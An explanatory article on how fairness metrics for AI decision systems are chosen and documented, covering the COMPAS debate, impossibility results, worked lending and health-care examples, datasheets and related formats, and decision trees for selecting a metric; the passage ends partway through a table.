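# Documentation and governance for choosing fairness metrics in AI systems

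## Why a fairness metric has to be chosen and justified

A fairness metric is a number that compares how a system treats two or more groups of people. Banks, employers, hospitals and courts use AI systems to help decide who gets a loan, an interview, a treatment or bail. They use fairness metrics to check whether those decisions disadvantage a protected group, meaning people whom law or policy protects from discrimination based on a shared characteristic, such as race or sex. Researchers have proposed many metrics. Some compare how often each group gets the good outcome, and others compare how often the system is wrong about each group. The same system can therefore be fair by one metric and unfair by another on the same data.

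COMPAS, a score that some US courts consult to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, made this widely known. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, answered that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, examined the same records and found support for both claims. She also showed that the claims are connected, because when two groups reoffend at different rates, a rating that is equally reliable for both will generally be wrong about them in different ways.

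No calculation can determine which of the two measures should apply. *A Review of Fairness and a Practical Guide* (Barr, Erdelyi and colleagues, 2024) observes that neither standards bodies nor scientists offer a universal definition of fairness, because what counts as fair varies with law, culture, politics and setting. Someone therefore has to choose a metric for each system, and the people the system classifies have good reason to ask why that metric was chosen.

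### Four cells and the metrics built on them

Suppose a lender uses a model to predict whether each applicant would repay, and approves those the model predicts would. Each applicant then falls into one of four cells, depending on the prediction and whether they would actually repay.

| | Model approves | Model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | True positive (TP) | False negative (FN) |
| Would default | False positive (FP) | True negative (TN) |

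In lending, "positive" means repaying, which is good for the applicant, while in the COMPAS debate it means reoffending. A false positive in lending is therefore someone who gets a loan and defaults on it, while a false positive in court is someone wrongly predicted to reoffend. Much confusion about fairness metrics comes from applying a conclusion from one setting to the other without noticing that the meaning of "positive" has changed.

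Five rates follow from the cells, and each can be worked out separately for each group:

- base rate, p = (TP + FN) / all applicants
- selection rate = (TP + FP) / all applicants
- true positive rate, TPR = TP / (TP + FN)
- false positive rate, FPR = FP / (FP + TN)
- precision, or positive predictive value, PPV = TP / (TP + FP)

Demographic parity holds when the selection rate is the same in each group, regardless of who would have repaid. The impact ratio is a related measure that divides a group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. Under the hiring guidelines of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024), federal agencies generally regard an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, which is known as the four-fifths rule. Because the rule uses a ratio, a gap of 10 percentage points can pass or fail depending on the rates. Selection rates of 90%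 and 80% pass, with a ratio of 0.89, while rates of 20% and 10% fail, with a ratio of 0.5. Under the guidelines, a smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it is based on very few people.

The next two metrics bring in the outcome. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, defined equalized odds as the condition that both the true positive rate and the false positive rate match across groups:

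TPR(A) = TPR(B) and FPR(A) = FPR(B)

They also proposed a weaker version, equal opportunity, which keeps only the condition on true positive rates. In lending, it requires that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one regardless of group, but it doesn't require equal chances for people who would default.

Predictive parity holds when PPV(A) = PPV(B), meaning that approved applicants repay at the same rate in each group. Northpointe applied this test to COMPAS by comparing the rates at which defendants rated high-risk reoffended in each group.

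### One loan model, measured five ways

The lender receives applications from 1,000 people in each of two groups, A and B. Of these applicants, 600 in group A and 300 in group B would repay. In each group, the model approves 80% of the people who would repay, and 80% of the people it approves do repay.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved (TP) | 480 | 240 |
| Would repay, refused (FN) | 120 | 60 |
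| Would default, approved (FP) | 120 | 60 |
| Would default, refused (TN) | 280 | 640 |
| Total approved | 600 | 300 |

| Metric | Group A | Group B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity (selection rate) | 60% | 30% | Fails |
| Four-fifths rule (impact ratio) | 1.0 | 0.5 | Fails |
| Equal opportunity (TPR) | 80% | 80% | Passes |
| Equalized odds (TPR; FPR) | 80%; 30% | 80%; 8.6% | Fails |
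| Predictive parity (PPV) | 80% | 80% | Passes |

The lender can truthfully report that, in both groups, creditworthy applicants have the same chance of approval and approved applicants are equally likely to repay. A critic can also truthfully report that group B gets loans at half the rate of group A, and that an applicant who would default has a 30% chance of approval in group A but less than 9% in group B.

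Better prediction would not close the gap in approvals, because a model that made no errors would approve exactly the 600 and the 300 who would repay, and its impact ratio would still be 0.5. Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity because it rules out the perfectly accurate model whenever the outcome is correlated with group membership. They also object that a lender could satisfy demographic parity by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it approved the same percentage of each. Both objections are sound if the recorded outcomes are trustworthy. But if past discrimination or poor records produced the difference between 600 and 300, the "perfect" model reproduces it, and the case against demographic parity is much weaker.

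### Why the metrics conflict

The split result in the table is not a quirk of the numbers. A few lines of algebra connect the rates, starting from the definition of precision. Since PPV = TP / (TP + FP), the number of false positives is

FP = TP × (1 − PPV) / PPV

In a group of n people with base rate p, there are p × n who would repay, so TP = TPR × p × n. There are (1 − p) × n who would default, and the false positive rate is FP divided by that number. Putting the pieces together, n cancels:

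FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

Chouldechova gives the same identity with 1 minus the false negative rate in place of TPR. The false positive rate is 1.5 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.30 for group A and 0.43 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.086 for group B. The last two factors are identical because the model has equal precision and an equal true positive rate in both groups, so the difference in false positive rates comes entirely from the base rates.

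The lender can choose where the inequality appears, but each option has drawbacks. If the lender wants equal false positive rates while keeping precision at 80% in both groups, it can't raise group B's false positive rate to 30%, because that would require a true positive rate of 280%. Lowering group A's false positive rate to 8.6% would cut its true positive rate to about 23%, so about 137 creditworthy people in group A would get loans instead of 480. If the lender gives up equal precision, it can satisfy equalized odds by keeping the true positive rate at 80% in both groups and letting group B's false positive rate rise to 30%. Group B then gets 450 loans, but all 150 additional loans go to people who default, and precision in that group drops to 53%. The impact ratio is then 0.75, still below four-fifths.

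The COMPAS case has the same structure. Chouldechova worked with records on 6,150 black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found recorded reoffending rates of 51% and 39% respectively. Because these rates differed and precision was roughly equal at the disputed cut-offs, the error rates could not also be equal. She calculated that to lower the false positive rate for black defendants to that for white defendants without changing precision, the tool would have to miss around 70% of the black defendants who did reoffend. Criminal history did not fully explain the gap. After adjusting for age, sex, number of prior offences and seriousness of the charge, the odds of a high-risk rating among people who did not reoffend were still 1.72 times higher for black defendants.

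Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a parallel result for systems that produce a probability instead of a yes or no. They considered three conditions that each seem reasonable. Calibration within groups means that, of the people in a group who get a score of 0.7, about 70% have the outcome. Balance for the positive class means that people who have the outcome get the same average score in each group, and balance for the negative class is the same condition for people who do not. A score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction. Similarly, a score can nearly meet all three only if the data nearly fit one of those two cases. These results hold whether an algorithm or a person assigns the scores.

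Both exceptions follow from the identity. If base rates are equal, the first factor is the same for both groups, so equal precision and equal true positive rates imply equal false positive rates. If prediction is perfect, PPV is 1, so the middle factor and the false positive rate are zero in every group. (For yes-or-no decisions, this second exception is slightly wider. A lender that never approved a defaulter would equalize all three measures even if it rejected some good borrowers, as long as it rejected the same share of them in each group.) Neither case is likely in lending or criminal justice.

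Equal base rates make it possible for fairness metrics to agree, but do not guarantee it. In an invented insurance example from *Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI* (Ruf and Detyniecki, 2021), a third of claims are fraudulent among both men and women, yet the model catches 50% of the men's fraudulent claims and 29% of the women's. Such a model performs worse for one group, and the impossibility results do not justify that difference. They apply to the disparity that remains after a developer has fixed what better data and modelling can fix.

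### What "context" means

Advice on fairness metrics nearly always includes "consider the context." Context covers several separate questions, and the answers can point to different metrics.

The choice of metric depends partly on who bears each kind of error. When a lender refuses someone who would have repaid, the applicant goes without a house or a car and the lender loses some interest. When it approves someone who defaults, the lender loses its money and the borrower ends up with a damaged credit record. A lender that worries most about shutting out good borrowers has a reason to use equal opportunity, which means approving an equally high share of creditworthy applicants in every group. Ruf and Detyniecki suggest roughly this for loans. In criminal justice, the errors are weighted differently. In estimates that Chouldechova cites, failing to flag a future offender counts for between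 2.6 and more than 15 times as much as a false alarm. These estimates are little help in judging fairness between groups, though, because the people wrongly flagged are not the people whom flagging protects.

Whether the system grants a benefit or imposes a burden also matters, and the same score can do either. A high risk score may lead to a longer sentence or to a place on a programme meant to help the person avoid reoffending. Chouldechova showed that if high-risk defendants get the maximum penalty and everyone else gets the minimum, the average penalty for people who never reoffend differs between groups by the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the range of penalties. If the range is twelve months and the gap is 20 percentage points, non-reoffenders in the group with the higher false positive rate serve 2.4 months more on average.

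The guidance in the literature is less settled here than it looks. Ruf and Detyniecki offer a rule of thumb that fairness often depends on precision when a positive prediction is punitive, and on the true positive rate when it brings help. Applied to COMPAS, that rule favours predictive parity, the metric COMPAS passed, although the extra punishment in Chouldechova's calculation comes from unequal false positive rates. Equal precision gives the label the same meaning in each group but does not equalise the risk of wrongly receiving it, which surely matters more to a defendant who will not reoffend.

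Equal opportunity, equalized odds and predictive parity all depend on the recorded outcome, which may not be reliable. A laboratory can establish from a biopsy whether a tumour is malignant, but reoffending is much harder to observe. According to FBI figures cited by Chouldechova, police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so some people recorded as not reoffending did reoffend. If police catch one group more often than another, the measured error rates are misleading. Other systems rely on a proxy label, a recorded quantity that stands in for the one that matters, such as health spending for health need. A lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so in practice the FN and TN cells of the loan table are guesses. It can calculate precision and selection rates from its own records, but to calculate true and false positive rates it has to estimate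 what the refused applicants would have done.

Even when records are accurate, an organisation must decide whether its system should reflect a difference in base rates. About 99% of breast cancers occur in women, and a diagnostic tool should reflect that. If exam results differ between ethnic groups because their schools differ, a university may decide that its admissions model should not reproduce the difference. Ruf and Detyniecki recommend metrics that ignore the recorded outcome, such as demographic parity, when an organisation regards the gap as an injustice to correct or cannot obtain reliable labels. Whether the gap is an injustice is a judgement about history and policy that a data scientist has no special authority to make.

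The law can also give a metric force in one setting and none in another. The four-fifths rule belongs to US employment law and does not govern lending. In credit, the question has been whether lenders are liable for disparate impact, which occurs when a seemingly neutral practice disadvantages a protected group more than others, regardless of intent. US credit regulations had included such an "effects test" since 1977, according to NCLC, a consumer-law centre. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a rule removing the test because, in its view, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not authorise such liability. The rule took effect on 21 July, though Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) cautioned that courts might not agree with the Bureau. Disparate-impact liability remains under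 the Fair Housing Act, as Mondaq (2026) noted. An impact ratio of 0.5 can therefore expose a mortgage lender to a claim that a car-loan company with the same results may no longer face under federal credit law.

The employment rule may be rescinded. CBS News' *DOJ finds EEOC violated civil rights laws* (2026) reported in June that the Justice Department had accused the commission of using its guidelines to push employers towards race-based decisions. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to rescind decades-old guidelines on unintended discrimination in hiring has gone to the White House for review. The description fits the 1978 guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule. Anti-discrimination law may also limit how an organisation can satisfy a fairness metric. Hardt and colleagues achieve equalized odds by setting different cut-offs for different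 groups, but a lender that did so would be treating applicants differently because of their group, which the law generally forbids.

### Documents, governance and three claims about them

These judgements are not visible in a finished model, so documentation and governance processes are used to make them explicit. A datasheet is a structured set of answers about how a dataset was made, what it contains and how people should use it. A model card briefly describes a model's intended use, evaluation results and limits. Governance processes determine who in an organisation chooses the metric, whom they consult, who signs off, and what happens when the system misses its target. Such records can have legal weight. Under the EEOC guidelines, federal agencies may infer adverse impact from an employer's failure to keep data on the impact of its hiring process if it employs fewer people from a group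 than the labour market would suggest.

People who recommend these practices tend not to distinguish three claims. The mildest is that documents make the choice visible, so that an outsider can find out that the lender used equal opportunity and why it accepted an impact ratio of 0.5. One can test this by reading what organisations publish. A stronger claim is that documents improve the choice, because a developer who has to write down a reason will notice an untrustworthy label or an overlooked group. Testing this requires comparing developers who work with and without the documents. The strongest claim is that documents change results for people, so that fewer creditworthy applicants in group B are refused, which only measurements of the deployed system can show.

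Explaining the choice of a fairness metric does not guarantee that the choice is good or that it will be applied. A lender can clearly explain a poor choice, or make an excellent one and never apply it to the approval threshold. Ruf and Detyniecki argue that recording the reasons for a metric will help to build users' trust, and they illustrate this with a worked insurance case that they call a thought experiment. The case shows that a developer can write the reasons down, but not whether doing so would change which metric is chosen or how people are treated.

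## What dataset documentation reveals about usable metrics

A lender could calculate most fairness metrics from a spreadsheet with three columns: each applicant's race, the model's decision, and whether the applicant repaid. The spreadsheet would not show who decided what counts as repaying, which applicants are missing, or how each applicant's race was determined. Those facts determine which metrics the data can support, and a developer who did not collect the data has to learn them from documentation.

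### Datasheets and related formats

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2020) proposed the format that many later ones build on. The idea comes from electronics, where every component has a sheet describing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. For a dataset, the creators write answers to more than fifty questions in seven groups.

| Group of questions | What the creators explain |
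|---|---|
| Motivation | Why they made the dataset, for what task, and who funded it |
| Composition | What each record represents, whether the records are a sample, what the label is, what is missing, and which subpopulations the data identify |
| Collection process | How and when they obtained the data, how they sampled, and whether the people concerned consented |
| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | How they altered the raw data, and whether they kept the original |
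| Uses | What the data have been and could be used for, what they should not be used for, and what could lead to unfair treatment |
| Distribution | Who can obtain the data, and under what licence |
| Maintenance | Who corrects errors, and how users hear about corrections |

The format is meant mainly to make creators think about their assumptions and the harm the data could do, and to give users enough information to decide whether the data suit their task. Gebru and colleagues recommend that creators read all the questions before collecting any data, while they can still change their plans. They worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers, and they oppose automating the process because creators would have no reason to reflect if software filled in the answers. Feedback from product teams at two large US technology companies showed that teams tended to skip legal and ethical questions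 that had their own section, so the final version spreads them across the other sections.

Other formats differ from datasheets mainly in subject and length. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) compares datasheets with data statements and dataset nutrition labels. Data statements are for language data and describe the language variety and the speakers. Dataset nutrition labels are quantitative and show how each variable is distributed and how variables vary together. A developer can read each group's base rate directly from a nutrition label that cross-tabulates group and outcome, and use a datasheet to judge whether to believe it. Healthsheet adapts the datasheet's questions to medical data.

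Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson (2022) worked with 12 teams at a large technology company to develop Data Cards, structured summaries that cover 31 aspects of a dataset. The cards are for people who decide whether and how to use the data, including reviewers who will never open the files. Participants in the research said that known gaps mattered as much to their decisions as known facts. This is especially true for fairness metrics, because a blank in the group column could mean that nobody asked, that the person declined to answer, or that someone removed the answer later.

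### From an answer to a metric

Developers first need to know how a dataset's labels were defined, because equal opportunity, equalized odds and predictive parity are only as reliable as the recorded outcome. In the COMPAS data, researchers count a new jail booking within two years as reoffending. Fabris and colleagues point out that the label therefore records re-arrest, which depends on where and how police work, so measured error rates could be equal across groups when the real ones are not. A datasheet that defines the label as "booked in jail for a new offence" gives developers a reason to doubt those metrics before calculating them.

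The way a dataset is sampled can change some metrics and not others. German Credit, a dataset from a bank in southern Germany that researchers often use to test fairness methods, contains only people who received loans, and its creators included extra bad loans to balance the two outcomes. The earlier example of a lender with 1,000 applicants in each of groups A and B can show the effect of adding bad loans. If someone builds a test set from those applicants and doubles the number of defaulters in both groups, the true and false positive rates do not change, because each is a share of people with the same outcome. Precision drops from 80% to 67% in both groups, and the impact ratio falls from 0.5 to 0.41, although the model is the same. If the extra defaulters came only from group B, predictive parity would fail too.

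A developer who knows how the creators of German Credit sampled its records can reweight them to recover the original rates of good and bad credit, but reweighting cannot supply outcomes for applicants the bank refused. The developer can therefore use the dataset to test how a model treats people who resemble past borrowers, but not to measure equal opportunity, which requires knowing what share of all creditworthy applicants the model would approve.

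Without group data, a developer cannot calculate any of these metrics, however good the label and sample are. Datasheets include a question about which subpopulations the data identify, how the creators identified them and how many people each contains. Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that creators often lack this information, sometimes because collecting it would compromise people's privacy. Missing group data also limits audits of hiring tools in New York City. Population totals are occasionally available when individual data are not, but no one can calculate a true positive rate from them because it requires each person's group, outcome and prediction together.

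A dataset can also have a column for a protected attribute that doesn't reliably identify the groups. German Credit has a variable that combines sex and marital status. Fabris and colleagues explain that one of its codes covers single men as well as women who are married, separated or divorced, although the original documentation implied that each code referred to one sex. Researchers can still split the column into "men" and "women" and calculate a precise-looking gap in approval rates, but they can't tell who is in each group.

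### Who belongs to each group

Even a complete race column doesn't show who chose the categories or who assigned people to them. In *Racial/Ethnic Categories in AI and Algorithmic Fairness*, Mickel (2024) argues that developers seldom justify their racial categories and even more rarely explain how people are assigned to them. In Australia, for example, "Black" can refer to Aboriginal people. A US lender that used Australian data with a column headed "Black" could calculate an impact ratio correctly and learn nothing about Black Americans.

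The COMPAS data put each defendant in one of six categories: African-American, Asian, Caucasian, Hispanic, Native American or Other. Mickel could not establish whether defendants chose their own category or what happened to people who belonged to more than one. It is also unclear when a record would list someone as Hispanic instead of Black or white. People of Middle Eastern and North African descent most likely appear as Caucasian, so a developer cannot use the data to check whether a model treats them worse than other white defendants.

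To test how much the choice of categories matters, Mickel trained six versions of a simple model on the COMPAS data, each time including defendants from a different mix of categories. Overall accuracy stayed between 67.4% and 68.0%, but the true positive rate among Hispanic defendants ranged from 35.6% to 46.7%. These percentages are consistent with a test set of about 100 Hispanic defendants, 45 of whom reoffended, which would make the difference only five people. The experiment also changed whose records the model learned from, so it does not isolate the effect of relabelling the same people.

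The categories an auditor uses can change the disparity measured in a single model. The version that Mickel trained on everyone had a false positive rate of 15.2% for white defendants, 22.8% for Hispanic defendants and 39.7% for Black defendants. If an auditor merged Black and Hispanic defendants into one "non-white" group, that group's rate would fall between the last two figures, depending on how many of each the data contained. The gap with white defendants could then be anywhere from 7.6 to 24.5 percentage points, even though the model's predictions would be the same.

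Mickel proposes a set of documentation questions called CIRCSheets to make these choices visible. They cover why the developers chose the categories, who decides which category a person belongs to, whether someone can belong to several, and whom the developers consulted. The datasheet's question on subpopulations overlaps with these but covers less. When Mickel filled in a CIRCSheet for COMPAS, many of the answers were "unclear" or "not documented." Answering such questions years later works less well than answering them at the time, because the people who assigned the categories may be the only ones who know how they did it.

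### A health algorithm that predicted cost

A well-known example of a misleading label comes from US health care, where health systems use commercial algorithms to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined one such algorithm, of a type that affects millions of patients. The study found that Black patients had considerably more signs of uncontrolled illness than white patients with the same risk score. The algorithm predicted health care costs instead of illness. Because Black patients had worse access to care, the health system spent less on them than on equally sick white patients, so the algorithm rated them as healthier than they were.

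Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers estimated this kind of change by simulation, without deploying a new algorithm. *Two Stories of Race and Algorithms*, a presentation by study co-author Mullainathan, describes the method, which replaces healthier white patients above the selection threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin are equally healthy. The figures therefore show how far the selection was from one based on health, but a hospital that retrained its algorithm on a different label might not get the same result.

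Mullainathan also reports that the algorithm was well calibrated by race for total health costs. Black and white patients with the same score had about the same costs, so an auditor who compared the scores with the label would have found the scores fair. An invented example shows how a proxy label can completely hide a problem. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 patients, and 300 patients in group A and 480 in group B need extra care. Group A has good access to care, so 80% of its patients in need have high costs, compared with only half in group B. Nobody else has high costs, so each group has 240 high-cost patients. The algorithm predicts high costs perfectly and selects all of these patients.

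| Measure | Group A, cost label | Group B, cost label | Group A, need label | Group B, need label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 24% | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| True positive rate | 100% | 100% | 80% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Precision | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Measured against the cost label, the algorithm satisfies demographic parity, the four-fifths rule, equal opportunity, equalized odds and predictive parity. Measured against the need label, 60 people in group A who need care go without it, compared with 240 in group B, so the algorithm fails equal opportunity and therefore equalized odds. If the same 480 places went to an equal share of the people in need in each group, group A would get about 185 and group B about 295. Equal opportunity would have been a sensible metric to choose here, but it would not have shown this disparity unless someone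 had also replaced the cost label with the need label.

Three answers in a datasheet could have helped to expose the problem. The first describes the label, which would have been health care costs. Anyone looking for patients in need of care should then have asked whether costs reflected need equally well in both groups. The second explains how the creators obtained the data, but it might have been falsely reassuring. Billing records can be accurate about spending, and the developers' mistake was in how they interpreted spending. The third covers anything in the data that could lead to unfair treatment. Creators could have warned users there about unequal access to care, but they would probably have left the warning out if they did not know about it.

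None of these answers would have shown the size of the disparity. Measuring it takes a second variable closer to health, such as test results or the number of chronic conditions. A developer could at least check the datasheet's list of variables to see whether the data contain one. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, argue that bias from badly measured proxies is harder to detect than other kinds and that the same forces apply well beyond health care. Chicago Booth's *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021) therefore advises organisations to define what an ideal algorithm would predict before they look at any data. The order matters because a team that starts with the available columns can easily spend its time checking how accurately the model predicts cost.

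### What a datasheet leaves to its user

The same dataset, with the same datasheet, can suit one use and cause harm in another. An insurer that wants to forecast next year's spending needs the cost label, and for that purpose a model that predicts lower costs for patients with worse access to care is working as intended.

A datasheet cannot settle the choice of fairness metric. Its questions cover known errors, past and possible uses, uses to avoid and possible unfair treatment, but none addresses which metric to apply. Gebru and colleagues write that datasheets "do not provide a complete solution to mitigating unwanted biases" and that dataset creators generally cannot anticipate every use or misuse. They add that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains or that a variable measures what it is supposed to measure, though it may hold enough information to show that the variable does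 not.

Dataset documentation can reasonably leave out the choice of fairness metric, since dataset creators rarely know who will be affected by the errors of a model that someone else builds. But they are well placed to say which metrics the data cannot support. For example, the bank behind the German Credit dataset could have stated that it recorded no outcomes for refused applicants, so nobody can use the data to calculate a true positive rate for all applicants. Developers can work this out from the documentation's answers on sampling and labels, but only if they know how the metrics are defined and read the two answers together.

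### The datasets on which researchers test fairness methods

Researchers who propose a way to satisfy a fairness metric usually test it on public datasets, and their results influence which methods developers trust. Fabris and colleagues surveyed 558 articles on algorithmic fairness from 2014 to mid-2021 and wrote short descriptions of 226 datasets. More than 100 datasets appeared in only one article. Adult, which comes from a US census survey, appeared in 118 articles, COMPAS in 81 and German Credit in 35. Fabris and colleagues wrote full datasheets and nutrition labels for these three and found serious problems in each.

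| | Adult | COMPAS | German Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | US population survey, 1994 | Broward County, Florida, defendants scored 2013–2014 | Loans from one German bank, 1973–1975 |
| Outcome to predict | Income above $50,000 | New jail booking within two years | Whether the borrower paid every instalment on time |
| Problem with the outcome | Arbitrary threshold; people tend to under-report income | Depends on policing | None as serious |
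| Problem with the sample | Old, and filtered somewhat arbitrarily | One county, chosen for convenience | Only approved applicants, with extra bad loans |
| Problem with group data | Outdated racial categories | Outdated racial categories; Hispanic treated as a race | Sex not recoverable |

The income threshold in Adult shows how a forgotten choice can affect a fairness result. It is hard to think of a useful decision that depends on whether someone earned more than $50,000 in 1994, and Fabris and colleagues note that measured accuracy and fairness are both very sensitive to the threshold. Moving it changes each group's base rate and therefore how strongly the metrics conflict. *Where to Intervene?* (2026), a benchmark of fairness methods, includes both Adult and a newer census dataset, ACSIncome, for which it sets the threshold at the median, about $38,000. The newer data remove some of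 Adult's problems, but researchers still choose the threshold, and it is not one that a lender or employer would recognise.

Researchers can keep repeating a dataset's errors after its documentation has been corrected, as happened with German Credit. In 2019, the statistician Ulrike Grömping published a report on the coding errors, along with a corrected dataset. Fabris and colleagues found articles that still used sex as a protected characteristic years later. *APFEx* (2025), which proposes a method for reducing bias across several characteristics at once, lists both sex and foreign-worker status among the sensitive attributes in German Credit and cites the 1994 version. The original documentation reverses the codes for foreign workers, so that fewer than 5% of the borrowers appear to be German. This error does not change the size of a gap between the groups, but it changes which group appears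 worse off. Fabris and colleagues call such failures a "documentation debt" and attribute it partly to poor documentation and partly to good documentation that never reaches the people who need it. Karen Boyd ran an experiment to test whether engineers notice more when they have a datasheet in front of them.

Researchers use different versions of the COMPAS data. Fabris and colleagues warned that the standard cleaning steps are not enough and that researchers have to make further choices, which makes results hard to compare. Among recent papers, *APFEx* uses 6,167 records and *Where to Intervene?* uses 5,050. *FairSplit* (2026) keeps only Black and white defendants but compares four groups defined by gender and age, the smallest of which makes up 5% of the data. Two papers can therefore both report that a method achieves equalized odds on COMPAS even though they use different sets of defendants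 and define the groups differently.

Despite these criticisms, *FairRF* (2026) runs experiments on all three datasets, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls Adult and COMPAS canonical benchmarks. Researchers still use these datasets because they come from real human processes, include protected characteristics and have different base rates across groups. This makes them adequate for checking whether an algorithm equalises the measured rates it is meant to, but results on them are much weaker evidence that a method will make a bank or a court fairer. Fabris and colleagues recommend looking for a dataset that fits the problem, and they published their 226 dataset descriptions partly to make that easier.

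### Machine-readable documentation

A newer approach is to attach machine-readable documentation to a dataset, so that it stays with the data and search engines can find it. Croissant, a metadata format from the AI engineering consortium MLCommons, does this for machine-learning datasets. In *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI*, Jain, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) extended Croissant with 20 properties that draw on datasheets, nutrition labels and Data Cards. These include fields for how people labelled the data, who those people were, known biases, limitations and recommended uses. Like the datasheet, the extension has no field for a fairness metric.

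Conferences have since made parts of the format compulsory. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, required Croissant files from authors in its datasets track in 2025. *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* (Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues, 2026) sets out a minimum set of responsible-AI fields that authors must also complete for 2026. The NeurIPS hosting guidelines call for information on selection bias, label bias and under-represented groups. Authors also have to explain what real-world concept their data measure and give evidence that the measurement is reliable. Someone who submitted health spending data as a measure of need, for example, would have to defend that claim. NeurIPS can reject submissions that leave the fields out.

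These rules bear more directly on the choice of metric than a general request for documentation does. But they apply only to authors who submit datasets to one conference, so they do not cover a bank's private loan records or researchers who only test a method on the Adult dataset. MLCommons (2026) reports that 700,000 datasets carry Croissant metadata, and version 1.1 of the format adds records of where data came from and rules about permitted uses. According to the NeurIPS guidelines, however, the main hosting platforms fill in only the core fields, such as the name, licence and file structure. Authors have to add information on bias themselves, so the 700,000 figure does not show how many datasets include it.

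The completed entry for *StereoTales* (2026), a dataset for finding stereotypes in stories written by language models, lists its intended uses as evaluating bias across 19 demographic attributes and comparing results in 10 languages. It also advises against using the dataset to train models. Users can follow this guidance without reading the whole paper.

Software can check that a documentation entry exists, but checking whether it is correct still takes someone who knows the data. In one of Jain and colleagues' examples, the biases entry for ROOTS, a large multilingual text corpus, mentions safety ratings "for each conversation." That description appears to belong to DICES, the dataset of rated conversations that they present just before ROOTS.

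## Procedures for matching a metric to its use

A developer can learn from a good datasheet which metrics the data can support, but there are usually several. In a foreword to Ruf and Detyniecki's guide, the computer scientist Toon Calders writes that practitioners get discouraged because any method seems to break at least one fairness criterion. In response, researchers have developed decision trees in which a developer answers questions about the system, and each answer rules out some metrics until one or a few are left.

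### Three decision trees

The University of Chicago's Aequitas fairness tree is part of a free toolkit for auditing models. *Aequitas* (Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues, 2018) describes the toolkit as suited to policy problems in which an agency can act on only a few of the cases its model ranks. The paper separates punitive interventions, such as a housing inspection that can end in a fine, from assistive ones, such as help with housing. *The Fairness Handbook* (City of Amsterdam, 2022) shows the whole tree.

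| Question | Where each answer leads |
|---|---|
| Should the system be fair in whom it selects or in the errors it makes? | Whom it selects: next question. Errors: skip to the labels |
| Equal numbers from each group, or equal proportions? | Numbers: equal selection parity. Proportions: demographic parity |
| Do you trust the labels? | No: counterfactual fairness. Yes: continue |
| Is the intervention punitive or assistive? | Punitive: next question. Assistive: skip one |
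| Punitive: whose treatment matters most? | Everyone: equal false positives per group member. People who receive the intervention: equal false discovery rates. People who should not receive it: equal false positive rates |
| Assistive: can you help most people in need? | Only a small fraction: equal recall. Most: continue |
| Assistive: whose treatment matters most? | Everyone: equal false negatives per group member. People who get no help: equal false omission rates. People in need: equal false negative rates |

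Some of these end points are familiar metrics under other names. Recall is the true positive rate, so equal recall is equal opportunity. The false discovery rate is 1 minus precision, so equalising it gives predictive parity. The false omission rate is the share of rejected people who should have been selected. Counterfactual fairness is a different sort of test, which holds when a person would have received the same decision if they had belonged to another group and their life had differed in whatever ways followed from that.

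The Fairness Compass (Ruf and Detyniecki, 2021) has nine questions, and most of the early ones concern whether to use the recorded outcome.

| Question | Where each answer leads |
|---|---|
| Does a policy call for boosting a disadvantaged group? | Yes: next question. No: skip to base rates |
| Equal numbers or equal proportions? | Equal selection parity, or demographic parity |
| Do base rates differ, and should the system reflect that? | No: metrics based on selection rates. Yes: continue |
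| Is there a reliable record of the true outcome? | No: metrics based on selection rates |
| Does a legitimate variable explain the gap? | Yes: compare selection rates among people who are alike in that variable |
| Did people's judgements bias the labels? | Yes: correct the labels, or fall back on selection rates |
| Does precision or recall matter more? | Precision: the predictive parity family. Recall: the equalized odds family |
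| Is the output a score or a yes-or-no label? | Score: calibration (precision) or balance (recall). Label: continue |
| Which errors matter most? | For recall, both: equalized odds. False negatives: equal opportunity. False positives: equal false positive rates |

The 2024 flowchart by Barr and colleagues uses twelve criteria and offers more metrics, including several based on AUC. AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen person with the outcome higher than a randomly chosen person without it.

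| Question | Where each answer leads |
|---|---|
| Are you assessing the data or the predictions? | Data: causal measures. Predictions: continue |
| What does the model produce? | A quantity, such as a price: similar treatment of similar people. Text or images: outside the flowchart. A class: continue |
| Do you suspect bias in the data? | No: similar treatment of similar people, if you can measure similarity. Yes: continue |
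| Does a rule require equity between groups? | Yes: demographic parity. No: continue |
| Is the output a score or yes-or-no? | Score: skip to the score question |
| Is the cut-off fixed? | No: use a score |
| Are base rates equal? | No: use a score |
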